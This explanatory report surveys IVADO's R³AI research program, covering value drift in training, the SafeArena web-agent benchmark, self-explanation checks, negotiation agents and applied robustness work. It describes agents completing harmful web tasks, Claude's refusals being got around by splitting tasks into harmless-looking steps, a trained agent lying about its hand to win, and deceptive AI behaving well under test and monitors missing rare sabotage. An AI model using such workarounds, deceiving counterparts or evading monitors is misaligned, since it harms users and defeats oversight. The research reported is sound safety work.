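IVADO and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on safety guarantees for language models from 14 to 18 April 2025. According to IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, the central question was how a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could remain safe and aligned with them. The organizers proposed comparing a Bayesian view of safety with one based on reinforcement learning. Bengio and McGill's Siva Reddy were two of the four organizers, and members of R³AI's safety group gave six of the 23 scheduled talks.

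The focus on superintelligence went well beyond the "short-term harms" in the group's research plan. Bengio's lecture covered how current training methods could lead to misuse or an irreversible loss of human control, according to IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Michael Cohen, a co-author of both the 2024 and 2026 papers, spoke about the risk of advanced reinforcement-learning agents causing human extinction. Other talks, including Reddy's on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), addressed present-day weaknesses.

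IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) covers talks that represented competing strategies, though it describes no disputes between named speakers. Bengio asked whether an AI without goals of its own would be safer. Ethan Perez of Anthropic spoke about using monitors to control untrusted AI systems, an approach that can begin without a theory of why a system is safe. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether human oversight that keeps up with more capable AI could provide mathematical guarantees. Many discussions also challenged the common practice of training models mainly to satisfy people's stated preferences.

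The sharpest disagreement came from members of the public, who interrupted a talk to call for a complete stop to AI development.

IVADO's support for the workshop is much clearer than its connection to the two papers. It sponsored 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend, but does not say whether the money came from the R³AI grant. It also planned a follow-up series of events that autumn on the risks of autonomous language-model agents.

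## Experiments on language models and AI agents

The safety bounds in Bengio's theory depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check in a large model. Members of the safety, machine learning and language groups have also tested existing models. Agents built on 2024 models carried out many harmful requests on imitation websites. Models' explanations of their own answers were unreliable. Ordinary training made negotiating agents greedy, but a method from Courville's team made most of them cooperative and hard to cheat, at least in short games.

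*Value Drifts* (2025) has the clearest link to the program because it credits R³AI's language and safety groups for part of its funding. The other papers are best read as related work by the same researchers.

### Where a model gets its opinions

When asked whether a country should admit more immigrants, a chatbot may argue for it, argue against it or stay neutral. Siva Reddy, who co-leads the language group, and several colleagues wanted to know which stage of training determines the chatbot's stance.

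After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has judged one to be better. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of several sizes in both stages. During training, they measured how likely each model was to support, oppose or stay neutral on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change.

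Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. In both cases, the model's answers shifted toward the most common stance in its training data. About 72 percent of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers normally choose such data to teach a model to follow instructions, and may not notice that it also changes the opinions the model expresses.

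Preference optimization on two popular datasets had little effect on the views the model expressed. The better and worse answers in those datasets differed mostly in style, so they provided little training signal for changing those views. To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always labelled the same side as better.

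This time the result depended on the training algorithm. When supportive answers on immigration counted as better, DPO moved the Llama model 0.53 toward support and SimPO moved it 0.15. PPO, which penalizes a model for departing from its earlier version, did not move it. When opposing answers counted as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

A developer who hopes to correct a model's values at the end of training may therefore need different preference data, and should also examine the data from the previous training stage. *Value Drifts* cites a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues, which reports that the same pattern applies to safety more broadly.

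The study measures what a model writes when someone asks for its opinion, which may differ from what it does on other tasks. A model could answer questions about immigration neutrally and still rank job applicants with foreign names lower. The results also may not apply to the largest commercial models, because their developers use private data and more elaborate training.

### Harmful requests to web agents

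A chatbot that refuses to write an abusive message may still post one when it controls a web browser. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents built on five models. Reddy, who helps lead the safety group's project on weaknesses in web agents, advised the team. The paper credits NSERC, CIFAR and Mila but does not mention IVADO.

The researchers built four imitation websites: a forum, an online shop, a code-sharing platform and a system for managing a shop. They prepared 250 harmful tasks, 50 each on misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. In one, the agent has to tell a customer that the shop will cancel an order unless the customer sends $50 to a private account. The researchers paired each harmful task with a harmless one that has similar wording and requires similar skills. They wrote 150 pairs by hand and the other 100 with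 help from GPT-4o mini, and reviewed all 500 tasks.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Normalized safety score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.4% | 34.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.7% | 21.5 |

The normalized safety score is the percentage of pairs in which the agent did not complete the harmful task, counting only pairs in which it completed the harmless one. GPT-4o scored 31.7, which means it completed the harmful task in about 68% of those pairs.

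Tur and colleagues designed the score to separate caution from incompetence, but it does so only partly. Llama refused far fewer harmful tasks than GPT-4o and still scored slightly higher, probably because it often tried and failed. The problem is clearer with Qwen. Human reviewers found that it completed 22 percent of the hand-written tasks, attempted and failed 77 percent, and refused almost none. Those failures are not very reassuring, because a more capable agent that refused as rarely would succeed more often.

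The paper gives two figures for the share of harmful tasks GPT-4o completed, 34.7 percent in the abstract and 22.8 percent in the conclusion. They probably come from different sets of tasks. The first figure matches 52 of the 150 hand-written tasks, and no whole number out of 250 would produce it, while the second is exactly 57 out of 250. The higher figure also appears to come from a language model that judged the agents' behavior, and the lower one from automatic checks of the websites.

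GPT-4o's lower figure, 22.8 percent, better represents the benchmark as a whole. It also changes the ranking, because Qwen completed 26 percent of the 250 harmful tasks, more than GPT-4o. Still, 22.8 percent is high for an agent that completed only 34.4 percent of the harmless tasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious of the five, but its refusals were easy to get around. When a person divided 49 tasks it had refused into ordinary-looking steps, Claude completed all of them. The person needed an average of 1.26 attempts per task. A defence that examines each instruction separately would have the same weakness, so a good defence needs to consider what a series of instructions would achieve together.

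Developers have since replaced all five models, so these percentages do not describe current agents. The benchmark is more useful as a repeatable test, since developers can run a new agent on the same pairs to see whether it is safer than earlier agents or just more capable.

The tasks also make harmful requests easier to recognize than they would be in practice. Their purpose is obvious, so a separate filter could catch many of them before they reached the agent. The filter would have more trouble with an instruction to delete every post by one forum member, which could come from a harasser or from a moderator dealing with one. The automatic checks can also miss harm. If an agent posts a reworded insult on a different page, the benchmark may record that the agent failed to complete the task.

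### Testing a model's explanation of its own answer

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls a model's explanation of its own answer faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if people find it convincing. Researchers have no correct explanation to compare it with, so they usually check whether the model's explanation contradicts its behavior.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, developed checks of this kind. Sarath Chandar now helps lead the safety group's project on making such explanations more faithful. For a restaurant review, one check could go as follows:

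1. The model reads "The soup was cold, but the waiter made our evening" and labels the review positive.
2. A researcher asks it to edit the review so that the label would become negative. It changes the ending to "and the waiter ruined our evening".
3. The researcher gives the edited review to the same model in a new conversation.
4. If the model labels it negative, the explanation passes. If the model still labels it positive, the explanation was wrong about the model's own behavior.

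This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the answer. The researchers also tested feature attribution, in which the model lists the words that mattered most, and redaction, in which it blanks out the words it relied on. On reviews like this one, the most faithful type was the counterfactual for Llama 2, feature attribution for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. The results also varied with the task, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

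Failing the check is stronger evidence than passing it. Almost any model would label a review negative if it said the waiter had ruined the evening, so the model can pass from general knowledge of how reviews work, even if something else, such as the word "evening", produced its first answer.

Researchers are still working on the problem, although Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon are now several generations old. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies the same type of explanation. It cites a 2025 conference paper, *LLMs don't know their own decision boundaries*, whose subtitle describes these explanations as unreliable.

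### Models that show their reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, which seems to offer something better than an explanation after the fact. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, makes these steps public. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of these steps led by Marjanović and Arkil Patel, covers the length of the reasoning, confusing inputs, cultural differences and safety. Patel also worked on the web-agent benchmark.

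The study found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an optimal length, beyond which more steps could make the results worse. The model also tended to return to ways of stating the problem that it had already explored, which kept it from trying new ones.

On safety, DeepSeek-R1 was also considerably more vulnerable than its counterpart without reasoning, and people could use it to undermine the safety training of other models. The comparison does not show that reasoning itself was the cause, because the further training that turns an existing model into a reasoning model may have made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Separating the two explanations would require several models that had the same safety training and differed only in how much they reasoned.

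A reasoning model's visible steps are easier to inspect than a hidden calculation, but they are still text the model generated and may leave out what determined the answer. The restaurant-review check can therefore help with reasoning models too.

### How ordinary training makes agents greedy

Two AI agents negotiating for different owners can face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects. In the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would score higher if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

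When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward cooperation and punish defection. Simple learning programs rarely learn to do this. Researchers have known since the 1990s that these programs tend to settle into permanent defection. Language models might do better because they have absorbed human ideas about fairness.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, including Courville, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with standard reinforcement learning, in which each agent tries only to increase its own score. All the models became greedy in all three of the study's games.

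One of the games, Trust-and-Split, involves conversation. In each round, two agents divide 10 coins. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 points each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both ask for a number of coins at the same time. If their requests add up to more than 10, they share the coins in proportion to what they asked for.

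In this example, the agents are Ana and Ben, and Ana has the winning hand. If both are honest and cooperative, Ana asks for 10 coins and Ben for none, so Ana gets 100 points and Ben gets 0. If both ask for 10, each receives 5 coins, worth 50 points to Ana and 5 to Ben. Over many rounds, each agent has the winning hand about half the time. The table gives the average points per round for each combination.

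| | Ben cooperates | Ben always asks for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 25, Ben 52.5 |
| **Ana always asks for 10** | Ana 52.5, Ben 25 | Ana 27.5, Ben 27.5 |

If Ben is greedy while Ana cooperates, he gains 2.5 points and Ana loses 25. If Ana then becomes greedy too, they each get 27.5, a little over half of what they could have had. The trained agents in the study also got exactly 27.5 each. They told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

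### Rewarding cooperation only when it is mutual

Piche and colleagues tried a simple remedy, training each agent to maximize the combined score. These agents averaged 49.9 points with one another, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, they got only 17.5 while their opponents got 50.6. They had learned to cooperate but not to stop when the other side took advantage of them.

Advantage Alignment is meant to teach both. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for small neural networks. Courville and Gidel, who co-lead the machine learning group, are co-authors. The first version appeared in June 2024, before the R³AI groups began work, and credits Courville's CIFAR and Canada Research chairs.

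The method changes the signal that an agent learns from. In reinforcement learning, an action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. Normally an agent repeats actions with a positive advantage for itself. Under Advantage Alignment, it uses this sum instead:

own advantage now + β × γ × (own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage now)

β sets the weight of the extra term, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes older rounds count for less. Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9. In the last round, Ana did 2 points better than expected, which now counts as 1.8. If Ana cooperates in this round, she will lose 1 point and Ben will gain 2. The sum is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2, or about 2.2, so Ana becomes more likely to cooperate. If she had done 2 points worse than expected in the last round, the sum would be about −4.2, and she would become less likely to cooperate.

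If β is too small, the agents become greedy again, and if it is too large, they can raise the extra term by doing badly, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

Small networks trained this way cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by agents that always defect. They also did well in a harder game in which seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if the group picks too many. The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 on average, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative and 0 for random play. That comparison used the best of 10 training runs, so a typical run may have scored lower.

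### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from 2024. They trained it eight times for each game and then had each version play 256 games against each type of partner. The table gives the average points per round in the coin game.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
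| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment recovered most of the benefit of cooperation and lost little to greedy agents. The average score of 41.6 includes two failed training runs, out of eight, that produced greedy agents. If those two each scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

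The last row shows that Advantage Alignment agents took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. They did the same in a second negotiation game, where they got 134 points and their partners about 103. An owner who wants a tough negotiator may welcome this, but it would be a problem if the trusting partner were a customer. An agent that resists exploitation is therefore not necessarily safe for everyone it deals with.

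The researchers also trained a greedy agent to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, the small Qwen model began to win after about 50 training steps. The Qwen model sometimes misstated which hand beat which, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. In one published exchange, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its opponent might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar result. When the opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the greedy agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

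Simple instructions were not a good substitute for this training. The researchers told an untrained model to cooperate first and then copy its partner's last move. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the two negotiation games.

The method may not transfer easily to other models. Three training runs with Olmo 3 all broke down after about 400 steps, and the model began to produce malformed text. The researchers had used the settings for Qwen unchanged, so better settings might help. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, which competing companies would be unlikely to share, although the trained agent can negotiate without them.

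### Companies, investors and climate risk

A later study, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) by Duque, Courville and colleagues, used a simulated economy instead of two players. AI agents played companies and investors facing heat waves, heavy rain and drought. A company can spend money to reduce the risk of such events, but every other company benefits too, so each would prefer the others to pay.

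The researchers proved, for a simplified version, that this conflict exists only when the effectiveness of spending falls within a certain range. If spending has too little effect, it isn't worthwhile for anyone, and if it is effective enough, a selfish company will pay for its own protection. In between, spending would help the group, but a selfish company would not do it. They then adjusted the full simulator to create this conflict.

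Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than agents trained in the ordinary way and spent the least on reducing risk. They shared the cost and spent mainly when the risk was rising. Training agents on everyone's combined reward worked poorly with more than two companies and two investors, probably because each agent had trouble learning which results came from its own actions.

The paper also explains why the method works. Early in training, an agent's expectations lag behind its improving play, so its results keep exceeding them. Its past advantages are then positive, and the formula pushes it to help others. The push fades as its expectations catch up, but by then the agents may have settled into cooperation. The method's success therefore depends partly on agents learning together from the start. In real markets, a new agent may instead meet competitors that settled into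 greedy behavior long ago.

The simulator is also a poor guide to climate policy because its agents train over many runs of the same simplified economy, while governments and companies get only one attempt and must deal with laws, elections and incomplete information.

### From short tasks to real harm

These experiments contribute to safety in different ways. The work on web agents and self-explanations finds faults that developers can try to fix. *Value Drifts* shows them where in training to look for one kind of fault. Advantage Alignment offers a remedy, but researchers have demonstrated it only in games and simulations.

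The coin game is artificial in an important way because both agents see the hands and the requests after every round, which exposes every lie immediately. An agent can punish cheating in the next round only because it knows the cheating happened. Consider an agent that is buying a used car for its owner and hears that another buyer has offered C$9,000. Advantage Alignment gives it little protection, because it may never learn whether that buyer existed and will probably never deal with the same seller again.

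The tasks in these experiments are also short. The negotiation games last 10 rounds, and each harmful web task is a single request on one site. Agents now work for hours on tasks with many steps, which gives them more chances to make mistakes and makes their behavior harder for people to follow. None of these experiments tests whether an agent hides its aims from the people who supervise it, which is the subject of Krueger's replication project.

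Short tasks are more practical for a program of R³AI's size. Training one agent for the coin game took about 48 hours on a single high-end chip, and the test against GPT-5 nano cost about US$300 in OpenAI fees. A group with C$65,000 a year for equipment could afford to repeat such experiments many times, which helps when two training runs in eight fail. Longer tests with several agents and real people would give better evidence about harm, but the same budget would pay for far fewer of them.

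## Robustness in neuroscience, health, ecology and supply chains

In R³AI's applied groups, robustness mostly means that a model still works when conditions change. It may have to interpret a new patient's brain signals, work in a different hospital or forest, or plan a supply chain for a month when a port is closed. The groups' methods for measuring uncertainty and testing models in new conditions can help AI safety, but they offer little protection against a system that deceives people or pursues its own goals.

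### AI for brain research

The grant proposed to make AI more robust by narrowing its gap with human intelligence, but the neuroscience group mostly uses AI to study brains. Its main goal is to build a *foundation model*, a large model that learns general patterns from varied data and can be adapted to particular tasks. IVADO's *Foundation models for neuroscience* lists possible uses such as detecting sleep disorders and predicting whether an epilepsy treatment will work.

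The model would learn from many kinds of data at once, including electrical recordings, brain scans, body movements, test scores and genetic information. Individual laboratories have small datasets, so the group wants to pool them.

One of the group's three lines of research is closer to the grant's original idea. It looks for brain-inspired design features that let a model learn from less data, a useful ability but a different one from coping with unfamiliar data. If such a feature works, it may reflect something real about the brain and help researchers build more brain-like models. Mila's *Portrait of Maximilien Le Clei* describes some evidence for this approach. Researchers adjusted audio models to match individual people's brain activity, and the models then did better on other listening tasks, especially those with little training data.

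IVADO does not appear to have released the foundation model. In September, it opened a call for projects of up to C$25,000 on some of the model's basic parts, such as software that converts recordings into a form the model can process (IVADO, 2026). The projects can run until 31 March 2027, so the full model will probably need money from the next funding round.

Neuro Galaxy, an international project, develops an open-source library for training models on brain data. The library and its companion tools give access to hundreds of datasets, according to *An Open-Source Ecosystem for Models of Multi-Modal Brain and Body Data*. Three of the project's five leaders are in the R³AI neuroscience group, Blake Richards as co-lead and Guillaume Lajoie and Matthew Perich as members. The other two work at universities outside the IVADO consortium, so the library is best treated as related work.

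IVADO wants to build the "world's first" multimodal foundation model for neuroscience, but others have already come close. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a model that predicts how a brain will respond to video, sound and language, based on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. IVADO's model could still be the first to combine so many types of recording and be fully open.

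### Reading movement from a new brain

Lajoie and Perich also helped develop POSSM, which predicts a monkey's hand movements from the firing of its neurons. No neuron in one animal corresponds exactly to a neuron in another, so a new animal is a hard test of robustness. In *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 140 recording sessions, then tried two ways of adapting it to new sessions. The first adjusts only the parts of the model that represent the new neurons and session, usually less than 1 percent of the model. The second does the same, then retrains the whole model.

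The table gives results for one version of POSSM. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average movement.

| Test sessions | No earlier training | Light adaptation | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar monkey, 2016 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Familiar monkey, 2010 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| New monkey, fixed targets | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| New monkey, random targets | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
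| Monkey from a new dataset | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Earlier training helped in all five rows when followed by full adaptation, but light adaptation did worse than training from scratch in four of them. With another version of POSSM, light adaptation scored 0.54 on the 2010 sessions, compared with 0.80 for training from scratch.

Earlier training therefore made the model easier to adapt, but the model still needed data from a new brain before it could decode that brain's activity. That may be enough for a brain implant, because a clinic can record some data from the patient first, but an AI agent may have to handle an unfamiliar situation without any such preparation.

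### How a medical model can fail in another hospital

One of the health group's three current projects, Compass, screens intensive care patients for potential organ donors. Sauthier, Bouchakri and colleagues developed the method with records from the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal (CHUM) and described it in *Automated screening of potential organ donors using a temporal machine learning model* (2023). Their neural network uses up to 72 hours of laboratory results, the medical specialty in charge of the patient, and whether anyone ordered a head scan. The study came out a month after the federal award, so it is background to R³AI rather than a result of it.

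The way the network handles missing tests could cause errors at other hospitals. If a patient has no new result for a test, the researchers reuse the last one. If there is none, they use a random value, usually in the normal range, because doctors often skip tests they expect to be normal. But a small hospital may not have the equipment for some tests, and the network would then receive mostly normal values for them even if the patient was very sick.

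The network might also do worse at a small hospital, which would receive few donors already identified elsewhere. Of the 397 potential donors in the study, 189 were sent to CHUM for organ removal after doctors at other hospitals had diagnosed neurological death. Sauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such donors may be easier to detect, partly because doctors order tests for them as donors.

According to the federal abstract, the program's health models would be "predictive, explainable and causal" and would work across communities and organizations. The organ-donor model is predictive, but the study does not establish the other properties.

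### The organ-donor figures

In results IVADO showed in October 2024, the neural network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.948. A logistic model, a much simpler formula that adds up weighted factors, had 0.941.

A model like this gives each patient a score, and the hospital chooses a cutoff above which it sends an alert. A lower cutoff finds more donors but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off at every cutoff. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen donor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-donor, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. In 1,000 such pairs, the network would rank about 948 correctly and the logistic model about 941.

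The 95 percent intervals were 0.912 to 0.973 for the network and 0.905 to 0.970 for the logistic model. They overlap almost completely, so they give little reason to prefer the more complicated model. But overlap alone does not prove that the models are equally good. When both score the same patients, an unusually easy group raises both results, so a proper test has to compare the models on the same patients.

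The 2023 paper made that comparison and found a larger, statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.014). Sauthier, Bouchakri and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a 2020 conference, which showed almost no difference. The table includes the scaled Brier score, which measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. Higher values are better for both measures.

| Version | Area: network | Area: logistic | Brier: network | Brier: logistic |
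|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 conference | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.313 | 0.432 |
| 2023 paper | 0.966 | 0.940 | 0.481 | 0.352 |
| 2024 slide | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.428 | 0.401 |

IVADO credited the 2024 figures to Michaël Chassé, the study's senior author and a co-leader of the health group, but cited no paper, so it is unclear why they favour the network less than the published ones. The network's advantage seems to depend on details of the data and analysis. The logistic model also used only the latest laboratory results, so some of the network's advantage may come from having more information.

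At the cutoffs chosen before the final test, each model found 67 of the 80 donors. The network raised 42 false alarms and the logistic model raised 37. When the researchers lowered the cutoffs enough to find 90 percent of donors, the network correctly ruled out 88 percent of non-donors, compared with 74 percent for the logistic model. The network also held up better in a simulation that used only data from 24 or 48 hours before the end of a patient's stay.

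Donors made up 12 percent of the test patients but only 2.1 percent of all the patients in the study, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. Among 1,000 typical patients, the network at its original cutoff would find about 18 of 21 donors and raise about 73 false alarms, which means only about one alert in five would be right.

The most useful alerts would be for donors whom doctors miss. *The promise of machine learning applications in solid organ transplantation*, a 2022 review, gives areas under the curve of 0.95 for the network and 0.78 for the logistic model on unreferred donors in the early version. This large difference may rest on very few people, since the 2023 test included only five such donors. The network also identified two potential donors whom both the doctors and a later audit had missed.

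Chassé said that models of this kind were not ready for clinical use and needed testing in several hospitals, according to *Spotlight paper in Nature Scientific Reports* from the Canadian Donation and Transplantation Research Program (CDTRP). CDTRP (2024) then funded a real-world test, again at CHUM, which can show whether the model still works on new patients but not whether it works in another hospital. The team does not appear to have published the results yet.

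A model described by Stanford Health Care has stronger evidence behind it, although it predicts a different outcome, whether a donor will die soon after doctors remove the breathing tube. Its area under the curve for death within 30 minutes was 0.833 in development and 0.831 in a later group of patients. A hospital could reasonably trust this consistent result more than a 0.97 from one hospital's old records.

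### New regions and rare species

The environment group aims to build models for many regions and species. IVADO says this is difficult because experts have labelled few observations, the Global North often has more data than other regions, the climate keeps changing, and rare species seldom appear in the records.

If a drone photographs 1,000 trees in Panama and 990 belong to common species, a model that never recognizes a rare tree could still be right 99 percent of the time. It would be useless for protecting rare trees, however. Giving every species equal weight in the score would expose the problem.

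If researchers choose test trees at random from the same forest used for training, the training data will include neighbouring trees in the same season and light. Leaving a whole forest out of training is a better test of how the model will perform somewhere new. This approach works less well for climate change because there is no data from the future. Researchers can train a model on older decades and test it on recent ones, but future changes may be different.

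One of the group's projects uses dried plant specimens to help a model recognize tropical trees in drone photographs. The model has to learn what a flat, faded branch on a sheet of paper has in common with a green crown photographed from above.

The group wants "reasoning" AI to learn causes, which also helps a model make predictions in new places. If surveyors mostly photograph trees near roads, a model may learn that a species grows best near roads. It would then make bad predictions for a roadless valley, and a park manager who built a road to help the species would harm it instead.

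### Giving up some average performance

Robust optimization chooses the plan with the best worst case among the situations the planner considers possible. Suppose a group of clinics needs 100 crates of medicine a month. An overseas supplier charges C$100 a crate and a local factory charges C$140. If a delivery fails, the clinics pay nothing for it but must buy emergency replacements at C$400 a crate. The planner expects the port to close one month in ten.

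| Plan | Normal month | Port closed | Average | Local factory flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overseas | C$10,000 | C$40,000 | C$13,000 | C$10,000 |
| Half from each | C$12,000 | C$27,000 | C$13,500 | C$25,000 |
| All local | C$14,000 | C$14,000 | C$14,000 | C$40,000 |

A planner who considers only port closures and uses robust optimization would choose the local factory. The factory costs C$1,000 a month more on average than buying overseas, but its worst month costs C$14,000 instead of C$40,000. The choice also does not depend on an exact forecast. If the port actually closed 15 percent of the time, the overseas plan would average C$14,500 a month and would no longer be the cheapest.

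The answer changes if the planner also considers a flood at the local factory. Buying everything locally could then cost C$40,000, and buying half from each supplier has the lowest worst-case cost, C$27,000. Robust optimization therefore protects only against the disasters the planner considers. Bengio's 2024 guardrail has a similar weakness, since its guarantee can fail if the true theory is not among those the system considers.

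The supply-chain group applies such ideas to wildfires, mining fleets and inventory, according to IVADO's *Supply chains and mobility systems*. The group also studies decisions that affect the data models learn from. For example, a shop that runs out of boots records the pairs it sold but not the customers who left without any, so a model that learns from those sales will order too few boots again. AI agents can have the same problem when their actions determine what data they receive next.

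### Searching for molecules and materials

The molecules and materials group uses AI to predict the properties of substances, propose new ones and choose which to test. The test results then improve the next predictions. Uncertainty estimates help with the choice because testing a substance with an uncertain prediction may improve the model more than confirming a confident one. The group's targets include antibiotics and solid electrolytes for safer batteries.

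One of its methods is the GFlowNet, which the safety group wants to use to find several explanations of the same data. Molecules are a good test of the method because a laboratory can check whether a proposed antibiotic kills bacteria, while checking an explanation of an AI system's behavior is much harder. The same kind of search could also help someone look for poisons, so progress may increase the risk of misuse.

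### Do the methods carry over to AI safety?

The safety group's 2024 plan also included the question of how to make AI behave better in unfamiliar situations, so the two areas overlap. Developers could test AI agents in much the same way as forest models. For example, they could train an agent to resist scams in emails and online shops, then test it on a scam in a calendar invitation.

The organ-donor figures also illustrate how hard it could be to detect rare sabotage by AI agents. If an agent sabotaged its work in one action out of 10,000, a monitor as accurate as the donor network would raise about 745 false alarms for every 10,000 actions and still miss the sabotage about one time in six.

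The methods are much weaker against deception. A patient's blood results and a storm do not change because someone is running a test, but an AI system that hides its aims might behave well whenever it recognizes one. Good results across many test settings could therefore be falsely reassuring. Robustness could make such a system more dangerous, because it would cope better with obstacles, including people's attempts to stop it.

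The applied work is therefore more useful against mistakes than against bad goals. It is still valuable because mistakes can do serious harm, but most of it counts as AI safety only under the broad definition. None of the 44 projects listed by the neuroscience, environment, health and supply-chain groups clearly meets the middle definition. Erick Delage's project on general methods for risk-aware reinforcement learning probably comes closest. Adding these 44 to the 66 projects already counted would reduce the share that meets the middle definition from 24 percent to about 15 percent.

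In October 2024, none of the applied groups named the safety group as a planned partner, and the safety group named only one of them, molecules and materials. But each applied group has at least one member who also leads a safety project: Bengio in neuroscience, Audrey Durand in molecules, Chris Pal and Tegan Maharaj in the environment group, Christian Gagné in health, and Dhanya Sridhar in supply chains. If the methods reach AI safety research, they will probably do so through these people.

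## Research and public guidance on ethics, governance and adoption

R³AI's governance and ethics groups (R4 and R5) mostly study the people, organizations and laws around AI rather than the systems themselves. Only two of their 26 listed projects clearly concern the behavior of advanced models. IVADO has also published guidance for political parties, governments, public purchasers and company boards. The guidance is not binding, and no outside body appears to check whether anyone follows it.

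### The governance group

According to IVADO, the governance group wants to overcome the "traditional opposition between innovation and regulation". One line of its research covers the legal, ethical and democratic aspects of AI governance, from frontier models (the most capable ones) to finished products. This includes safety and security, promoting innovation, and helping companies comply with the rules. The other line covers the skills and tools that organizations need to adopt AI.

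Of the group's 14 projects, five belong to the first line, eight to the second and one to both, so more than half are mainly about adopting AI well. Frontier models do not appear in any of the titles, although Bei Jiang's methods for estimating rare failures of language models could apply to them.

Researchers on the legal projects look for gaps in existing rules. Pierre Larouche, a law professor at Université de Montréal, and AJung Moon, a roboticist at McGill, study "embodied" AI, which acts through a machine such as a robot. If a delivery robot knocks someone over, the injured person may not know whether to sue the shop, the robot's maker or the company that supplied the software. Larouche is also working with Foutse Khomh and Dalia Gesualdi-Fecteau on a "toolbox" for experiments in AI governance. In another project, Vincent Denault asks whether AI lie detectors strengthen prejudice and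 weaken human agency.

Other projects are about people at work. Pierre-Majorique Léger and three colleagues want to help professionals who use AI stay aware of what is happening around them. Antoine Grenier Ouimet studies the psychology of people who have to use language models. In health care, Aude Motulsky and seven colleagues are developing a way to measure whether an organization is ready for AI.

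### The ethics group

The ethics group tries to anticipate the social problems AI may cause, with particular attention to marginalized communities. IVADO gives it three lines of research. The first works like an observatory, following new developments and imagining where they could lead. As part of this work, the group published a monthly newsletter from February 2025 to February 2026. The second line is about power, including who controls data and who decides how AI is used. The third covers ethical theory and its use in organizations.

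The group's most distinctive method is "co-construction", IVADO's term for research in which members of the community help to choose the question and decide what happens to the results. The group uses it mainly in its work with First Peoples. It also has a separate function for First Nations projects, and the only project listed there is the one on Huron-Wendat legends.

IVADO acknowledges that trust with First Peoples can take a long time to build. The group's small grants last one year and are not renewable, so a researcher could spend most of the year getting to know a community and have to stop just as the joint work began.

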